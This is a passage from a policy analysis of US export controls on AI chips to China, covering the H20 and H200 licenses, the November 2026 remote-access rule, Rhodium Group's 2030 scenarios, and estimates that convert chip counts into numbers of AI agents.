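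If China copied every American advance at once in the stable gap case, x would be zero, but the hardware gap would halve only about every seven years. Even without compounding, a nine-to-one lead in chips would still be three to one after seven years. At present, even that decline is hard to see. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports that the computing power Broadcom shipped in Google's TPUs doubled between the second and third quarters of 2026. The increase was about 1 million H100-equivalents, slightly more than ChinaTalk's median estimate for all the domestic chips Chinese companies had at the end of 2025.

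## Estimating what an export decision changes

An export decision changes a country's AI workforce only through the chips that start or stop running because of it:

change in agents = (chips installed because of the decision − chips the buyers would otherwise have used) × agents per chip

Governments and newspapers rarely report either number in the brackets. They report licenses, sales and deliveries, which differed widely from one another in 2025 and 2026.

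### The H20 and the H200

Nvidia designed the H20 to stay within US export limits, but in April 2025 the US government told the company it would need a license to sell the chip to China. In July the government said it would grant licenses, and in August it agreed to grant them in return for 15% of the revenue. By then Beijing was urging Chinese companies not to buy the chip, so the reversal led to few sales.

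In December 2025 President Trump said he would allow sales of the more powerful H200 to approved Chinese customers. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), in force since January 15, replaced the presumption of denial with case-by-case review for chips, including the H200, that fall below set limits on arithmetic and memory speed. An exporter must certify that the sale will not delay chips for American customers and that the buyer is not a military user, and an independent American laboratory must test each shipment.

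The rule also caps volume. For each chip model, the total performance sent to China may not exceed half of what American customers have received, so China can get at most a third of the two countries' combined supply of H200s. The overall American compute advantage can exceed two to one, because American companies also buy newer chips that Chinese companies cannot buy.

The Commerce Department approved the sale of 879,000 Nvidia and AMD chips to Chinese companies between December 2025 and May 2026, according to *US signed off on sales of nearly 900,000 AI chips to China* (AsiaOne, 2026). Tencent's licenses covered 150,000 chips and Alibaba's 75,000. But in July, *US licenses widen Nvidia H200 access in China, but shipments remain minimal* (Li, 2026) still described deliveries as negligible. The first known deliveries came in August, according to *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case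 import licenses* (James, 2026), which also reported that most of each company's allowance had to stay outside the mainland.

AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026) reports that Nvidia sold $2.4 billion worth of licensed chips to China in the quarter that ended on October 25 and then stopped. At $20,000 to $30,000 each, that would be 80,000 to 120,000 chips. Several large internet companies had each obtained about 10,000. These figures are hard to reconcile with the 600,000 H200s reportedly waiting in Hong Kong, which would have cost at least $12 billion. Nvidia may have sold many of them in earlier quarters, or the count may be too high.

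For most of 2026, Beijing's import limits held back H200 deliveries more than Washington's rules did, so counting all 879,000 approved chips as working chips would greatly overstate what the licenses changed. As long as Beijing's limits remain the tighter constraint, tightening or loosening the American rule on the H200 changes the number of Chinese AI workers only slightly.

### The rule on remote access

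Since November 2023, Chinese companies have needed a license to buy restricted chips even through foreign subsidiaries, as the Bureau reminded exporters in May 2026. They could still rent such chips abroad. On November 16 the Bureau announced a rule to stop these rentals. The Treasury and the National Security Council had written the rule, which took effect on publication three days later.

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) makes three main changes:

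- Suppliers need a license to send advanced chips to any data center that provides "significant" computing power to companies headquartered in China, Macau or other countries under a US arms embargo. Data centers that already serve such customers have 90 days to get one.
- Exporters need a license to ship advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, unless the chips are for American companies that meet reporting requirements.
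- Chinese chip designers have fewer ways to get advanced chips made by foreign factories.

The rule also formally ends the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing system from January 2025 that the government never enforced. Washington may punish countries that tolerate evasion, for example with import restrictions, according to *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026).

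Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that "significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance in one data center or a group of linked ones. A chip's total processing performance is its speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it processes. An H200 scores about 15,800, so the threshold is roughly 760 H200s. If those chips ran only agents, they would support about 3,000 of them at the middle values used earlier.

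That threshold is low for training but may be less effective against deployment. A Chinese company that rented 700 H200s in each of 100 unconnected data centers could not easily train a leading model on them, but it could run about 280,000 agents, because agents doing separate tasks don't need to be in the same place. Chips used to recommend products or videos also don't need a license, and the government would have to notice if a customer began running agents on them.

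### What 100,000 H200s would add

James put each company's allowance at up to 100,000 H200s. To convert that many into agents, we can scale the earlier 1,000 tokens per second for a Blackwell chip down to 400 for the less powerful H200. If half the chips run finished models, at half their capacity, and each agent uses 50 tokens per second:

100,000 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 400 ÷ 50 = 200,000 agents

The 200,000 agents would work as many hours as about 840,000 full-time employees. They would add 3.5% to China's AI workforce at the end of 2025, estimated at about 5.7 million agents using the same values. They equal 0.7% of the roughly 30 million agents the United States could run. The ratio of American to Chinese agents would fall from 5.3 to 5.1.

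The number of agents is much less certain than the percentages. With the 1.4 agents per chip that Artificial Analysis measured for the H200, the estimate would be 35,000 agents instead of 200,000. The rest of China's stock includes many older chips, which would probably also run fewer agents than the formula gives, so the percentages would probably change less.

We also have to subtract the compute the buyers would have acquired without the sale. If they would have smuggled in 30,000 similar chips, the sale adds 70,000 chips and 140,000 agents. If Beijing let them import H200s only when they also bought Huawei chips, the sale could add more than 100,000 chips' worth of compute.

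Chinese companies would probably use all the new agents, since evidence from late 2026 suggests these companies are short of chips, but the economic gain would be small. Even if AI labor earned a tenth of China's national income, far more than it does now, a 3.5% increase in AI labor would raise output by about 0.35%. The sale wouldn't change much for cyber attacks or drones either, because China could already spare enough chips for those tasks.

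For a single company, though, 100,000 chips is a lot. Buying them would triple the supply of a lab that already had 50,000. By the square-root rule, the lab's research would go about 1.7 times as fast if it used all 150,000 for that work. A sale that barely changes the national headcount can therefore matter a great deal to the quality of one lab's next model.

The same method allows a comparison with the other decisions:

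| Change | Effect on the number of Chinese agents | Share of China's AI workforce |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 H200s arrive | +200,000 | +3.5% |
| All 879,000 approved chips arrive | +1.8 million | +31% |
| Another 1.5 million H20s arrive, counted by arithmetic speed | +450,000 | +8% |
| The same H20s, each counted as one H100 | +3 million | +53% |
| Chinese companies lose all the chips they rent abroad | −2.1 million | −36% |

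The second row assumes every approved chip is as powerful as an H200. The two H20 rows differ because of the chip's fast memory, and the true effect is probably between them. The H20 could therefore have been more important than the H200 for the headcount argument, even though it is much worse for training. The remote-access rule could remove about ten times as many agents as a sale of 100,000 H200s would add, but only if the Bureau grants few licenses and Chinese companies can't replace what they lose.

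### Rhodium's two scenarios

*Recursive Self-Denial*, published by the research firm Rhodium Group on December 2, 2026, projects the effects of different American policies by 2030. It compares the compute installed in the United States with all the compute available to Chinese companies. In the transactional scenario, Trump makes a deal that lets Chinese companies rent American chips, but only through large American cloud companies. In the strict scenario, the United States enforces its rules on remote access and smuggling and withdraws the H200 licenses.

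| American policy | Gap in 2027 | Gap in 2030 if Chinese chip production stays weak | Gap in 2030 if it grows strongly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transactional | 7 to 1 | 5 to 1 | 3 to 1 |
| Strict | 12 to 1 | 17 to 1 | 5 to 1 |

Strict enforcement doubles the gap in 2027, from 6 to 12. It reduces China's compute more when Chinese chip production is weak. If American compute in 2030 is the same under both policies, China has 71% less compute under strict enforcement than under the transactional policy when its production is weak, and 40% less when it is strong.

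A chip in the United States that a Chinese company rents could count toward both sides of Rhodium's ratio. If half of China's compute in 2030 were rented this way, a gap of 5 to 1 would really be 4.5 to 1. But the United States could cut off those chips in a crisis, which would widen the gap to 10 to 1. The two policies differ in both who controls China's AI workers and how many there are.

Rhodium Group thinks the most likely result is a muddle between the two scenarios, because rivalries in the White House and fear of Chinese retaliation will keep the United States from committing to either.

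### The case for selling

Nvidia co-founder Jensen Huang and his allies think tighter controls push China to become self-reliant sooner and waste a chance to keep it dependent on American compute. They also expect self-improving AI to be another step in normal progress, so they see less danger in selling chips now.

If Huang is entirely right about self-reliance, strict enforcement causes strong Chinese production and the transactional policy keeps it weak. By Rhodium's figures, the gap in 2030 would then be 5 to 1 under either policy. Strict enforcement would still give the United States a larger lead in 2027, but China would enter the 2030s with its own chip industry instead of rented chips that Washington could switch off. Huang's case is therefore strongest for the years after Rhodium's projection ends.

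Selling also brings in money. AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026) reports the research firm's estimate that the November rule has delayed or cancelled $12.58 billion of AI cloud business. The long-run loss may be smaller because AI chips are scarce, so other customers can buy much of what Chinese companies would have rented. If the shortage ended, the United States would lose more revenue by refusing to sell.

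China's dependence on American chips gives the United States leverage only if Washington can take away something China needs. A chip that a Chinese company owns keeps running when exports stop, so Washington can threaten only future supply. Renting gives much stronger leverage because the chip's owner can cut off access immediately. Huang's argument about dependence is therefore a better argument for renting chips to China than for selling them, although American officials would have to watch for Chinese companies using rented chips for military work.

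Beijing also knows about this leverage, and it restricted imports of the H200 after Washington had approved them, even though Chinese companies wanted more compute. That restriction weakens the claim that selling chips would keep China from developing its own. But Chinese companies might resist the import limits more if they could count on steady American supplies. American export controls also do give Huawei customers who would have preferred Nvidia.

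### Doubts about China's chip production

Anthropic and others doubt that China can close the gap soon. Anthropic cites a figure of 4% for Huawei's 2026 output relative to Nvidia's. That would be about 600,000 H100-equivalents if the average Nvidia chip counts as 2.5 H100s. The 879,000 licensed chips would have added more compute than that.

To rise from 4% of Nvidia's output to half, Huawei's output would have to grow 12.5-fold relative to Nvidia's. That would take about 3.6 years if Huawei's annual growth factor were twice Nvidia's, and more than 6 years if it were 1.5 times Nvidia's. Huawei would also need enough advanced memory and chipmaking equipment, which the United States and its allies restrict.

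Those who expect faster progress can answer that China doesn't have to match Nvidia to weaken the controls. In Rhodium's strict scenario, strong production still leaves a gap of 5 to 1 in 2030, but that is much smaller than 17 to 1.

### Why timing matters so much

Export controls deny China chips now but might speed up its own production later. Suppose Chinese companies could get 1 million H100-equivalents a year from abroad if the United States allowed it, and 200,000 if it didn't. Suppose also that Chinese factories make 500,000 in 2026, and that their output grows 40% a year without controls, or 60% with controls that bring them more customers and government support.

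| Policy | Chips acquired from 2026 to 2027 | 2026 to 2029 | 2026 to 2032 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sales allowed, production grows 40% a year | 3.2 million | 7.6 million | 18.9 million |
| Controls, production grows 40% a year | 1.6 million | 4.4 million | 13.3 million |
| Controls, production grows 60% a year | 1.7 million | 5.4 million | 22.9 million |

If export controls don't affect Chinese chip production, China has fewer chips at every date than it would without controls. If controls increase Chinese production, China has almost 30% fewer chips through 2029, but its total passes the no-controls total in 2031 and is about 20% higher by the end of 2032. The early chips matter even less by then, since many will have worn out or become obsolete.

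These growth rates are guesses, but they show why people who agree about Huawei can disagree about export controls. Amodei expects the critical period between 2026 and 2030. Controls would help the United States in those years even in the last row of the table. Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040. If he is right and controls speed up Chinese production, they would leave China with a larger AI workforce when it matters most.

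If leads compound, the case for acting early is stronger, because a small difference in 2028 could grow into a large one later. Early intervention also worked better in RAND's simulations, though these modeled a follower trying to hold back the leader. If leads fade quickly, the United States has less reason to accept a stronger Chinese chip industry in the 2030s in exchange for a larger lead today.

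American domestic policy also depends on timing. Rhodium Group points out that if self-improving AI is dangerous enough to justify speed limits, the United States can risk slowing down only if China does too. People who want those limits are therefore among the strongest supporters of strict export controls.

### China's response and the risk of retaliation

The November rule began to have effects before its deadline. Nanos and colleagues relay reports that Nvidia told its manufacturing partners to halt shipments of AI servers to four Southeast Asian countries and that banks have paused loans for related data centers. On November 23 the Commerce Department also added Megaspeed, a Singapore company under investigation for supplying American compute to Chinese customers, to its list of restricted companies.

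According to AIAIAI.FYI, SemiAnalysis expects Chinese labs may respond by training models at home and running them overseas. If they can spread the work over many small data centers, they could keep more of their AI workers than their models' slower progress would suggest.

China can also retaliate against other industries. In September 2025 the US Bureau of Industry and Security extended its restrictions to companies at least half owned by blacklisted firms. The next month, China announced broad controls on rare earths, which manufacturers need for motors, electronics and weapons. Each government then suspended its measure for a year. The Bureau's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) continues the American suspension only until January 10, 2027.

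Such retaliation could cancel much of what chip controls gain, because it would restrict the inputs that AI workers depend on. In the earlier two-input example with an elasticity of 0.5, suppose the United States has 9 units of AI labor, China has 1, and each has 1 unit of the other input. A control that cuts China's AI labor by 20% lowers Chinese output by 11%. If China responds by cutting America's other input by 10%, American output falls by 9%. The control would hurt China less today, because AI labor earns a much smaller share of income than in this example, but a shortage of materials would still hurt American factories.

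### What to watch

The exemption for chips already on their way ends on December 21, 2026. The suspension of the rule on affiliates runs out on January 10, 2027. Public comments on the remote access rule close on January 19, and they could lead the Bureau to change the threshold. Data centers that already serve Chinese companies must have a license or stop serving them by February 17.

| Evidence to collect | Supports the headcount argument | Counts against it |
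|---|---|---|
| Chinese AI services after the February deadline | Companies ration users or raise prices, although their models remain good | The amount of work their agents do keeps growing at the old rate |
| Licenses for remote access | The Bureau grants few, and rented compute falls | It grants many, or customers move to small data centers |
| Huawei's yearly output compared with Nvidia's | It stays below about 5% | It climbs quickly toward a quarter or more |
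| The gap between Chinese and American models | It stays small, but American agents do far more work | It grows to more than a year and explains most of the American advantage |
| Output in industries that use many agents | It rises with the number of agents | It barely rises because other inputs are scarce |
| Length of the American lead | The lead in agents at work lasts several years | Chinese chips or better use of agents erase it within a year or two |

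If a shortage of chips keeps Chinese models a year behind, export controls work mainly by making each AI worker less capable. That would count against using the number of AI workers to measure what the controls change, but it wouldn't weaken the case for the controls.

An increase in the work Chinese agents do after February can mislead, since it might come from more smuggling, new software that runs more agents on each chip, or a rule that has been easy to avoid. Black-market server prices can help distinguish these causes. High prices would suggest that chips are still scarce, while falling prices together with growing use would suggest that Chinese companies have found another supply.
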